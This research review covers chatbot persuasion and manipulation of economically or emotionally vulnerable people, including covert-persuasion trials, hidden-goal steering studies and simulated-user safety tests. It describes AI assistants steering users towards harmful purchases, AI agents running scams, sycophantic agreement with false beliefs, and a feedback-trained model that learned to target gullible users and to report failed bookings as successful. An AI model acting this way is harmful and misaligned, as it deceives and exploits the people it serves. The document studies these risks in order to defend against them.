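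This result is too imprecise to rule out that repeated exposure matters. The effect changed by −0.003 SD for each standard deviation increase in predicted openings, with a confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.038. At the top of that range, someone one standard deviation above average in predicted openings would move about 0.07 SD, which is twice the average effect but still small.

Covert persuasion had a larger effect in a pilot on the same platform. For eight days in July, when users brought up social media and mental health, the chatbot argued to some that social media is beneficial and gave others a balanced account. The two groups' opinions differed by 0.17 SD during the pilot and 0.10 SD three weeks later, and the difference had nearly vanished after nine weeks. The chatbot was allowed to argue at length, which may explain the larger effect, but the topic and comparison group were also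 different. It was instructed to stop arguing as soon as a user expressed personal distress, so the pilot can't show how covert persuasion affects people while they are telling a chatbot about their distress.

People in the basic income trial's covert persuasion group were also slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased (0.12 SD) and trying to persuade them (0.13 SD), and slightly less willing to keep using it (0.11 SD). This reaction protects people only if they feel free to switch to another chatbot. People who rely on a chatbot for emotional support may find switching harder, though the trial did not test this.

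### Who moved more in the field

Velez and colleagues planned comparisons of 17 subgroups. The covert effect was larger among the platform's heaviest users and among people who had used AI a moderate amount before the study, but chance could explain most of the differences between subgroups. People who trusted the platform moved 0.060 SD, compared with 0.021 SD for those who did not. A gap of at least that size would appear about 38% of the time even if trust made no difference. Greater trust also went with more persuasion in Talk2AI and in Canada, but this result adds little support for that link.

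The researchers also recorded household income on a six-level scale. They do not report in their written results whether poorer people changed their views more, and their list of background characteristics does not include employment, debt or anxiety.

A comparison by income could have missed a moderate difference between richer and poorer people anyway. By the same calculation as for the Canadian trial, a difference between the poorest fifth and everyone else would have to be at least about 0.13 SD to be reliably detected in the covert arm, nearly four times the average covert effect. For the open conversation, it would have to be at least about 0.19 SD, half of that conversation's average effect.

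### Would people in economic trouble create more openings?

Economically threatened people would plausibly give a chatbot more openings to persuade them. Someone who has just lost a job may ask about unemployment benefits, a CV or an overdue credit card bill, and the hidden instructions told the chatbot to look for these subjects. Over the eight weeks, participants had an average of about 18 conversations that gave the chatbot a possible opening to mention basic income. It did so in 11% of them, or about two per person. If a newly unemployed person had twice as many openings, the chatbot would mention basic income in about four conversations at the same rate.

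This is an inference, because Velez and colleagues do not report openings by income. They could check part of it by combining their income data with the conversation logs.

Even if people in economic trouble create more openings for AI persuasion, they might not be persuaded more. In this trial, the people predicted to create the most openings did not change their views more than others, and people who often discuss the economy may already have firm views about it. Someone living on unemployment benefits has probably thought harder about guaranteed incomes than someone who has never needed help.

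Poorer people are also less likely to use chatbots at all. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, in which 41% of lower-income people used chatbots, compared with 49% of middle-income and 66% of upper-income people. "Lower" meant less than about $52,000 a year for a household of three. Lower-income users would need, on average, about 1.6 times as many opportunities for AI persuasion as upper-income users (66 ÷ 41) for the two income groups to have the same number per person.

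People with less money do not reliably use chatbots more than others, even where their need may be greater. Pew Research Center (2026) found that upper-income adults and college graduates were more likely than others to consult chatbots about health. The same may be true of questions about money, but some upper-income users may themselves be under economic threat. A laid-off software engineer with a large mortgage, for example, may count as upper-income in a survey, use chatbots every day and be close to losing the house.

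### Who takes distress to a chatbot

One in ten US adults uses chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to Gottfried and colleagues. The share is one in five among adults under 30, and women are slightly more likely to do this than men. The survey did not measure their anxiety, and the published results do not break the figures down by income.

Smaller studies suggest that some people turn to AI because they lack other help. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) collected accounts from 53 people who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis. Many had low incomes. The paper notes that poorer Americans have less access to mental healthcare, which could partly explain this. But the participants volunteered through the website and newsletter of a charity, Mental Health America, so they may not be typical.

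*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) describes a survey of people who had recently had suicidal thoughts, self-harmed, needed emergency or inpatient mental healthcare, or had symptoms or treatment for a diagnosed condition. Because everyone surveyed had also used a chatbot for support, the study can explore why distressed people turn to AI, but it can't show whether they do so more often than others.

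Company data cover far more people but mostly capture acute crises. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users who show certain signs in a given week. The last column below applies those shares to 800 million weekly users, which *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites as a minimum.

| Sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
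|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. OpenAI also warns that small changes in how it detects such rare conversations can greatly change the estimates. None of the three signs measures ordinary anxiety, so a person worried about an unpaid gas bill would probably not appear in the table.

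Sharma and colleagues, who work at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, come closer to linking distress to influence. They used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations with it from a week in December 2025. About 1 in 300 showed severe vulnerability, meaning an acute crisis or badly impaired judgement. Isolation, relationship trouble and mental health problems were the most common kinds, but some of these users described financial collapse or losing their home.

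The researchers also looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could lead people to believe something false, hand over their moral judgements or act against their own values. These conversations were more common when users were more vulnerable. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, more vulnerable users also more often showed signs of actual disempowerment, such as acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. This second pattern may point to greater susceptibility, because the users being compared all had a risky conversation, much as the people compared in a measure of susceptibility all received a message.

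But the study did not assign similar messages to vulnerable and stable people. Vulnerable users may talk about different topics, and about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Vulnerable users may also reveal more about what they did next, which makes any harm easier to detect. And because Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, they could not follow a person over time.

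The false beliefs they found arose most often when Claude flattered users by agreeing with what the users already thought, such as a suspicion that relatives were spying on them. This isn't persuasion in the usual sense. Strengthening a frightened person's belief can do serious harm, but a trial in which chatbots argue against people's views would not measure that harm.

### Heavy use and emotional reliance

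Frequent use increases exposure, but someone may talk to a chatbot for hours about a divorce and ignore all its advice.

In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Their conversations also had more emotional content. Participants largely decided for themselves how much to use ChatGPT, so the study doesn't show whether heavy use harms people or unhappy people use it more.

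Lonely people do seem to seek out chatbots designed as companions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which reviews research on attachment to AI, cites a study of students who used such a chatbot. About 90% of them were lonely, a much higher share than among comparable students. But this again doesn't show how the chatbots affect their users.

Random assignment can separate the two. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to either chat with the companion Replika or play games for three weeks, to test whether those who were lonely or struggling with their mental health would be more affected. It measured social health and relationships, however, so even a clear difference would not show that lonely people are easier to talk into a belief or a purchase.

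Companions may also be less habit-forming than many people fear. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion every day or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. But an average across 183 people can easily miss rare, severe attachment. If 0.15% of them were as attached as the users in OpenAI's estimate, the expected number in the whole trial would be 0.3 people.

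### An overstated danger or a hidden minority

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracy. Their evidence is strong for covert political persuasion. Opinions in the same population shifted ten times as much in a survey conversation as in eight weeks of ordinary use, even though the researchers had chosen a topic on which opinions should be easy to change and had created extra openings for persuasion. People also seldom bring up elections themselves. In a week of US conversations with Claude in September 2026, 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%.

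A small group of users could encounter far more persuasion without noticeably changing the average. Suppose that 2% of users are in serious financial trouble and have long conversations that move them by 0.36 SD, while nobody else moves at all. The average effect would be 0.007 SD (0.02 × 0.36), which is too small for the trial to detect because its margin of error was about 0.035 SD.

The trial provides no evidence that this group exists, and it was unlikely to create one because the hidden instructions limited the chatbot to a sentence or two per conversation. Even the third of participants with the most predicted openings had fewer than two persuasive conversations each in eight weeks, so the trial did not test what happens to someone who discusses debts with a persuasive chatbot every night.

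Covert political persuasion may also be a poor model of the risks that people in economic trouble face. The chatbot in the trial had to slip basic income into conversations about something else. Someone who asks which loan to take has already raised the subject, so a chatbot designed to promote a particular lender could do so throughout the conversation. The trial's open conversations may therefore be a better guide to its influence than the covert ones, although changing someone's opinion about a policy is different from getting them to borrow money.

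## Manipulative assistants in financial and emotional decisions

Two research teams have tested how advice from an assistant with a hidden goal affects people's decisions. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied more than 10,000 people, and a team led by researchers at Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong ran a much smaller trial. Both teams found that these assistants changed many people's choices, but neither study shows whether people who are anxious or short of money are easier to manipulate.

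### Investment advice with a hidden goal

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The studies covered public policy, finance and health. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the US version) between a stable fund and a risky one. They then learned more about the funds in one of three randomly assigned ways, and divided the money again:

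- **Cards:** they read six cards of analysts' opinions that favoured one fund.
- **Non-explicit steering:** they had at least five exchanges with the model, which had hidden instructions to promote one fund without deceiving people or inventing misinformation.
- **Explicit steering:** they had the same kind of conversation, but the hidden instructions told the model to use specific manipulative tactics.

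The researchers counted a belief as flipped if someone switched from mostly favouring the unpromoted fund to mostly favouring the promoted one. They counted it as strengthened if someone who already favoured the promoted fund moved at least half of the remaining money into it. For example, someone who started with 60% in that fund had to end with at least 80%.

Participants could also ask to discuss their plan with a financial adviser. Finally, they received a $1 bonus (or a local equivalent), which they could keep or stake on their chosen mix of funds. They believed the staked money could double, stay the same or halve.

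| Outcome in the finance studies | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Staked bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which can make an effect sound larger than it is. With explicit steering, 327 people flipped and 175 did not, so the odds were 327 ÷ 175 = 1.87. With cards, the odds were 153 ÷ 282 = 0.54. The odds ratio is 1.87 ÷ 0.54, or about 3.4, but the share of people who flipped did not quite double.

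These outcomes also do not measure harm directly. The model promoted the safer fund to some people, so a flip could reduce someone's risk. Staking the bonus was not obviously a mistake either. If the three results were equally likely, a staked dollar would return an average of ($2 + $1 + $0.50) ÷ 3 = $1.17. People also staked the bonus on their own final mix, so someone who had resisted the model's advice could still stake it.

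### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

The studies separate how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) from how often people's beliefs or behaviour change (efficacy). To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to check the public policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. This model detected at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

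The explicitly steered model used these tactics more than three times as often but was hardly more effective. On public policy, 49% of people flipped after talking to it, compared with 46% under non-explicit steering and 31% with cards. Chance could explain the difference between the two kinds of steering. A test that only counts manipulative sentences could miss a model that changes many minds without them.

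Some tactics may even backfire. People changed their beliefs less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it maligned another group or cast doubt on outside sources of information. But these are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear mainly when people were already resisting. The averages could also hide a minority of worried people whom frightening claims do persuade.

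The researchers did not count tactics in the finance conversations. The large effect there may have come partly from manipulation and partly from a one-sided but accurate explanation of the funds. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation may have helped people engage with the technical details more than the cards did.

### Differences between topics and countries

The model did worst on health, where it promoted one of two invented food supplements. Explicit steering flipped 55% of people's preferences, compared with 46% for cards, but non-explicit steering flipped only 41%. The model may have done worse here partly because the health cards were unusually persuasive, since they presented supposed reviews by other users. Participants also found the model less helpful and more repetitive on health than on the other topics.

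Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and public policy, Indian participants were more willing to commit to an action, such as giving up part of their bonus for a supplement trial, even though their beliefs strengthened less often. But these comparisons combined the experimental conditions instead of subtracting the effect of the cards in each country, so they don't show that the model influenced Indian participants more. Differences between countries also can't be treated as differences between richer and poorer people.

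Akbulut and colleagues did not ask about income, debt, job security or anxiety in their published questionnaire. They asked about participants' skill with AI and attitudes to it. In the finance studies, they also asked about attitudes to financial risk and included three financial literacy questions. The published results do not compare the model's effect between participants who differed on any of these measures. Participants answered the questions after the conversation, so the conversation could have changed their answers about risk.

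Even if the finance studies had asked about income, they might not have shown whether poorer people were more susceptible. With both kinds of steering combined, the share of people who flipped was 29 percentage points higher with the model than with the cards. By the same calculation as for the Canadian election trial, a comparison between the poorest fifth and everyone else could reliably detect a difference in that effect only if it were about 19 points or more.

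Google DeepMind uses these tests to help judge whether its models reach a risk threshold for harmful manipulation. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), the company's summary of the research, cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

### Purchases and emotional problems

Unlike the Google DeepMind studies, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared manipulative assistants with one that tried to help. The researchers randomly assigned 116 people to decisions about purchases and 117 to decisions about emotional problems. On behalf of an imaginary user, each person considered three situations, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work.

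Every situation had one best option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a product that probably did not exist, one that was over the user's budget, and one with a low initial price but costly subscription fees. For the emotional problems, the best option was dealing with the problem actively, and the harmful ones were avoiding it, venting without reflection, and blaming oneself.

Participants rated the options, talked with an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again. All the assistants ran on GPT-4o and had access to the participant's personality scores. The neutral assistant had instructions to serve the user's interests. The manipulative assistant had a hidden goal of promoting one harmful option, and a third assistant had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery and guilt. The table shows the percentage of decisions that shifted.

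| Decision and shift | Neutral assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, towards harm | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchase, towards the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problem, towards harm | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problem, towards the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

These figures come from the detailed results, and the abstract gives slightly different ones for purchases (35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the assistant with a hidden goal). A shift towards harm also includes switching from one harmful option to another, so not all of the 60% who shifted with the manipulative assistants had first preferred a good purchase.

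Adding the list of tactics barely increased the harmful shifts, much as explicit steering added little in most of the Google DeepMind comparisons. Few participants mentioned that the assistant seemed to have a motive of its own. In the purchase decisions, 13% did so when the assistant had only a hidden goal, and 29% when it also had the list of tactics. The researchers did not ask about this directly, so more people may have been suspicious.

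Because the purchases were imaginary, participants had no money at stake. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used a real product. In that study, 2,012 frequent eBook readers chose a book to receive from a catalogue in which a randomly selected fifth of the books were "sponsored". Of those using an ordinary search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them. Labelling the sponsored books and warning people in advance reduced the chatbot figure only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. However, choosing a sponsored book is much less harmful than falling for a scam, and most people who had kept their book still wanted it after learning about the promotion.

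People do not always change what they do with money after discussing it with an AI. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with 572 people, some of whom acted as advisers. The others had a chance to win £97 and decided how much of it to give to charity. Discussing the decision with ChatGPT or another person did not change the amount. A seller's hidden goal may matter more than the conversation itself.

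### Results by personality and employment

Sabour and colleagues used a regression to test whether age, work, personality and other personal characteristics were associated with worse decisions. They scored each decision as −1 for a harmful shift, 0 for no change and +1 for a beneficial shift.

Emotional stability, which is roughly the opposite of trait anxiety, had no clear link with either kind of decision. For purchases, its coefficient was −0.02 for each point on the personality scale, with a margin of error of about 0.08, so people several points apart could still differ substantially in either direction. To protect participants from distress, the researchers had also excluded anyone who reported a current mental or physical illness, which probably removed some of the most anxious people.

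People with higher self-esteem made better purchase decisions (a coefficient of 0.02 per point, P = 0.03). This fits the idea from the advice experiments that people who doubt themselves rely more on others, but self-esteem had no clear link with the emotional decisions. The regressions tested 27 characteristics or categories for each kind of decision, 54 tests in all. Two results were statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, compared with the roughly 2.7 (54 × 0.05) expected by chance if none of the characteristics mattered.

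Sabour and colleagues also write that unemployed people tended to make more harmful financial decisions, perhaps because of financial strain. The evidence for this is very weak. Their data group unemployed people under "other" work status, which can also include students and retired people. Only 14 people in the purchase group had this status, nine of whom talked to a manipulative assistant, and the result was not statistically significant (P = 0.08).

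Even a clear result would not have shown that these people were easier to manipulate, because the regression estimated one coefficient for each characteristic across all three assistants, including the neutral one. Testing susceptibility to manipulation would have required an interaction between the characteristic and the type of assistant, like the one between income and conversation in the petition example.

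### Does financial strain predict fraud?

Research on ordinary fraud has measured money troubles more directly, and its results vary by type of scam. *Does One Size Fit All?* (DeLiema, Li and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,375 people in the United States and Canada who had reported a scam to a consumer organisation. It defined people as financially fragile if they could not raise $2,000 within 30 days in an emergency.

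Financially fragile people were more likely than others to lose money to scams that promised a job, a loan or a prize, but less likely to respond to scams that used threats, such as a fake tax bill. Someone who needs a loan has more reason to answer an offer of one, and someone with no spare cash may be unable to pay a false debt. So financial strain may change which scams people respond to without making their judgment worse in general.

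Higher earners were also more likely to lose money to the promising scams. This is consistent with the result for fragile people, because someone can earn a lot and still have no savings. Financial Planning's *Highly confident investors struggle to detect fraud, FINRA finds* describes a poll that offered 1,004 US adults a "risk-free" investment returning 25% a year. 74% of those earning at least $100,000 missed the warning signs, a higher rate than among other respondents.

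Surveys of fraud victims can't easily show whether stress came before the fraud or after it. *A Moment's Notice* (Williams, Choi-Allum et al., 2022) found that US fraud victims reported an average of 4.0 stressful life events, compared with 1.9 for people who had not lost money. Victims had also encountered 58% more scams, so greater exposure could explain part of their losses. Fraud itself also causes distress. *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization*, a review of research from several continents, found that victims had more anxiety and depression than others.

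Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization*, avoided some of this confusion by measuring vulnerability first. In 2018, 304 Americans with an average age of 62 answered six questions about how they handled their finances and felt about them, including how often everyday money decisions made them anxious. By 2022, 12.5% of those with high vulnerability scores had reported fraud, compared with 4.8% of those with medium scores and 1.9% of those with low scores. Income did not predict fraud.

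This is the best evidence here that worry about money comes before fraud, but it is based on only 19 victims. Also, one of the six questions was about how often someone had talked the person into spending or donating money against their initial wishes, which is close to asking whether they are easy to persuade. The published analysis does not separate that answer from the one about anxiety.

### Scams run by AI

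AI can already do much of a scammer's work. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes a week-long study of the trust-building conversations used in romance scams. An AI agent earned more trust than human operators did and got more people (46%) to comply with a request. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) found that AI-written phishing emails deceived 11% of 108 older volunteers.

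Tests have mostly examined victims' characteristics other than financial strain. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason* (2025), a study of AI tools for spotting scams, found that people under 25 fell for fake job offers more often than older people. They may have been more interested in finding work, less experienced, or both. *Evaluating AI-Enabled deception vulnerability amongst Sub-Saharan-Africa migrants* (2026) found that people whom scammers had targeted before were the most vulnerable, and that people who checked suspicious messages were less vulnerable. Sending money to relatives abroad did not predict vulnerability, but it doesn't measure hardship, since people need some money to send.

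*I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tested an online scam on four types of buyer, ranging from credulous to guarded. Ten AI models played sellers who offered a free item and asked the buyer to pay for delivery. Each model had 30 conversations with each type of buyer, and 61% of the 1,200 conversations ended in payment. The buyers were also AI models, so the experiment shows that models will run the scam but not how often a real person in debt would pay.

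### Why the same loss can do more harm

Even if financial strain made no difference to susceptibility, manipulation could still do more harm to poorer people. Suppose a chatbot persuades 5% of users to pay £200 for a worthless training course, whatever their savings. The average loss is £10 per user at every level of savings, but losing £200 can do more harm to someone with little saved.

| | Larger savings | Smaller savings |
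|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | £10,000 | £250 |
| After the loss | £9,800 | £50 |
| Share of savings lost | 2% | 80% |
| After a £150 car repair | £9,650 | £100 short |

Without the scam, both people could have paid for the repair. Now the person with smaller savings must borrow £100 or go without the car. The scam has cost that person £225 if the loan adds £25 in fees and interest, or £290 if going without the car means missing a £90 shift. The person with larger savings has lost only £200.

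Economists often represent this difference by assuming that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of a person's money, so that losing a given percentage hurts everyone equally. The harm from a loss is then:

harm = ln(money before) − ln(money after)

If we count only savings, the harm is 0.02 for the first person and 1.61 for the second, about 80 times as much. That exaggerates the gap, because people also live on their income. If both are about to receive £1,500 in wages, the harm becomes 0.018 and 0.121, about seven times as much for the poorer person. The ratio depends on the assumptions, but the loss hurts the poorer person more in both calculations.

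Borrowing after a loss may be especially expensive for people who already feel short of money. *Scarcity mindset's positive association with using alternative financial services* links that feeling to greater use of non-bank lenders and services, which often charge high fees.

In practice, victims do not always lose the same amount. A scammer can take £5,000 from someone with £10,000 in savings but not from someone with £250, unless that person borrows. The harm can also be psychological. The review of fraud's psychological effects links very large losses to serious psychiatric problems, but it describes Spanish research in which victims had poorer mental health than other people regardless of how much they had lost.

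## Tests with simulated vulnerable users

A chatbot can harm distressed people more than others even if they are no easier to persuade, because its replies depend on what the user writes. In most of the persuasion trials, the chatbot had fixed instructions and the researchers measured how people responded. In ordinary use, the advice may get worse when someone sounds desperate. Suppose a chatbot recommends a ruinous loan in 1% of conversations with calm users and 4% of conversations with frightened ones, and in both groups one in ten of the users who get the recommendation follow it. The frightened users will take out the loan four times as often (in 0.4% of conversations, compared with 0.1%), although the two groups are equally susceptible.

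To test this, researchers need different kinds of people to talk to the same chatbot. Recruiting people in crisis would be slow and could endanger them, so researchers often use simulated users, which are language models instructed to play a person with a given profile.

### Training a chatbot to please

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and ratings from ordinary users, such as a thumbs-up, cost nothing to collect. But people sometimes approve of advice that is bad for them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns from such ratings. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and repeated three steps:

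1. The model replied to simulated users, many of whom described a problem such as gambling, overspending or drinking.
2. A second language model took each user's point of view and rated the reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers trained the model towards the top-rated sixteenth of conversations and away from the bottom-rated sixteenth.

At first, every simulated user with such a problem gave high ratings to replies that encouraged it. Within a few rounds, the model learned to write such replies. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets wanted permission to take medicines from work and sell them to pay for gambling. The trained model called her plan clever and advised her how to avoid getting caught.

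Few real people would reward a reply like that, so Williams and colleagues then had only 2% of the users in these therapy-style conversations reward one. Background notes described this 2% as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and everyone else as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and kept giving the others appropriate advice.

Some simple algebra shows why such a small group can matter. Let *p* be the share of users who reward harmful encouragement, *g* the rating points gained by encouraging one of them, and *l* the points lost by encouraging anyone else. Encouraging everybody raises the average rating only if:

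*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *l*

When *p* is 0.02, the gain would have to be more than 49 times the loss. But a model that can tell the two groups apart can encourage only the 2%, which raises its average rating by *p* × *g*, however small the group is.

In follow-up experiments, the model learned whom to target without a note that someone was gullible. Half the users rewarded harmful encouragement. When those users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to use favourite colour as its cue. When the opening messages were identical, it had to work out whom to encourage from the rest of the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded harmful encouragement and 20% of conversations with the others. Signs of debt or anxiety could presumably become a cue in the same way if people who showed them tended to reward bad advice, but the experiments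 did not test this.

Two obvious fixes worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings, but it backfired in one where the model had to book tickets through a faulty system. The model trained without the filter learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, while the one trained with it learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to spot.

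Standard tests also missed the problem. The model that targeted the 2% scored about the same on benchmarks for flattery and toxic language as it had before training, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought it safe.

These experiments show that training on approval can produce targeted harm, but not how often it does so in commercial chatbots. The researchers simulated the users, deliberately made their ratings easy to exploit, and used small models from 2024. The 2% were vulnerable only in that they rewarded bad replies. They already wanted to gamble or drink, and the experiment did not measure whether they were easier to persuade.

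### Flattery in everyday chatbots

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, became a public controversy in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI later said the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and that this and other changes had probably weakened an existing check on flattery. The incident resembles what Williams and colleagues had warned about, but it is not evidence that the update treated vulnerable users differently from others.

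Real users sometimes reward risky replies. In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues reported that conversations with at least moderate "disempowerment potential" received thumbs-up ratings more often than Claude's conversations usually did. They also tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training. It sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher, even though its developers had trained it to give high scores to helpful, honest and harmless replies. Conversations with at least moderate disempowerment potential became more common in Claude's user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, partly because the mix of people leaving feedback may have changed.

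Training a chatbot to sound caring can also make it less accurate, especially with people who are upset. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found this in all five of the language models it tested. The increase in errors was about 19% larger when users mentioned their emotions. The models did particularly badly when a user expressed both an emotion and a false belief. A chatbot trained this way might therefore be less likely to correct a frightened borrower who wrongly thinks a missed payment leads to prison than a calm borrower who thinks the same.

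These errors could build on each other during a conversation. Dohnány et al. (2025) describe a feedback loop in which a user voices a suspicion, the chatbot agrees, the user becomes more certain, and the chatbot agrees even more strongly with the user's next message. They call this a "technological folie à deux", after the psychiatric term for a delusion shared by two people.

### How SIM-VAIL works

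Some of the same researchers then built SIM-VAIL, an automated test of how chatbots behave with users who have mental health problems. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, combined five vulnerabilities with six intents, meaning things the user wants from the chatbot. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. The simulated users wanted the chatbot to do one of the following:

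- confirm a belief
- approve a risky action
- reassure them or excuse them from something they feared
- become their main emotional support
- agree that their symptoms were nothing serious
- agree that their symptoms were admirable

The test ran three conversations for each of the 30 combinations with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total (5 × 6 × 9 × 3). Claude Sonnet 4.5 played every user, with instructions to sound natural and steer the chatbot towards the user's intent without revealing it. One manic user, for example, was excited about large financial bets and wanted support for them. The simulated users could not ask for explicit methods of self-harm, violence or crime. Conversations lasted up to ten turns, where a turn is one message and one reply.

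Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, then scored each conversation for risks such as supporting dangerous actions or encouraging dependence. The main score rated "concerning behaviour" from 1 (none) to 10 (clearly harmful). Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored each turn separately.

### Does the automated judge agree with doctors?

To check the turn scores, 27 doctors rated 375 exchanges without knowing which chatbot had replied or what scores the judge had given. The judge's scores correlated with the doctors' ratings at 0.49. When two doctors rated the same exchange, their ratings correlated at only 0.41.

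The doctors disagreed so much that even a perfect judge could not have matched them closely. If each doctor's rating combines an opinion that all the doctors share with a random personal error, a judge that captured the shared opinion exactly would have a correlation of √0.41, or about 0.64, with a single doctor. The actual judge's correlation was 0.49, about 77% of that.

The judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for a single doctor, though a single doctor's judgment is not very reliable. The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, calls the result "substantial agreement with clinicians", which seems generous. Most of the doctors did not give a specialty, and general practice was the most common among those who did, so a panel of psychiatrists might have agreed more.

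GPT-5.2 also scored the conversations, and its ratings of overall risk correlated at 0.91 with those of Claude Opus 4.5. The scores therefore don't depend much on which of the two models assigns them, but they could still be wrong, since language models may make the same mistakes.

### Who got the worst replies

The table shows where the average scores for concerning behaviour were highest and lowest.

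| What varied | Most concerning | Least concerning |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Psychosis and mania | OCD |
| Intent | Having symptoms admired, or relying on the chatbot emotionally | Getting reassurance or an excuse to avoid something |
| Chatbot | Grok-4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Replies were also especially concerning for certain combinations of vulnerability and intent, as when depressed users romanticised their suffering, manic users played down their symptoms, or psychotic users treated the chatbot as the only one they could trust.

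The five vulnerabilities do not include ordinary anxiety. The closest is OCD, which involves frightening thoughts and a constant need for reassurance, and it drew the least concerning replies. SIM-VAIL therefore offers little support for the idea that chatbots behave especially badly with anxious people. However, the danger in OCD often comes from repeated reassurance, which keeps the person checking and asking again, even though each reply may look harmless on its own.

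Weilnhammer and colleagues also simulated psychologically healthy users with the same six intents, in 18 conversations per chatbot. The chatbots behaved better with these users, but the comparison isn't a fair test of vulnerability because the healthy users also had milder problems. They were considering things like overspending or quitting a job, while a manic user might be planning to work extreme hours without sleep. A chatbot could score worse with the manic user because of the request, the illness or both.

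The judge may also have been stricter when it could see that a user was vulnerable. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) reports such an effect. A language model rated the safety of financial and health advice from three chatbots, with and without a description of the person asking. When the description showed that the person was highly vulnerable, the model's rating of the same advice fell from about 5 to about 3 on a seven-point scale. Kempermann and colleagues did not check these ratings against human experts, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

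### How conversations get worse

Scores for concerning behaviour tended to rise as SIM-VAIL's conversations went on, fastest with simulated manic and psychotic users. Some conversations worsened gradually, some worsened soon after the first reply, and others recovered. Testing each chatbot with a single question would have missed much of this.

An additional experiment showed that the user's words were partly responsible for the chatbot's concerning replies. In each of 518 conversations, the researchers found the first seriously concerning reply (7 or more out of 10) and rewrote the user message before it in a calmer way, keeping the same character and situation. They then had the chatbot reply to both versions. Its replies to the calmer version were much less concerning. This is good evidence that the same chatbot behaves worse when a user pushes harder, but it doesn't isolate the effect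 of distress, because the rewritten messages also put less pressure on the chatbot.

The researchers then replaced the concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The *Peer Review File* (2026), which contains the reviewers' comments and the researchers' answers, reports that the chatbot's next reply scored 0.68 points lower than in the original version, and its fifth reply still scored 0.42 points lower. One early correction can therefore make the rest of a conversation somewhat safer.

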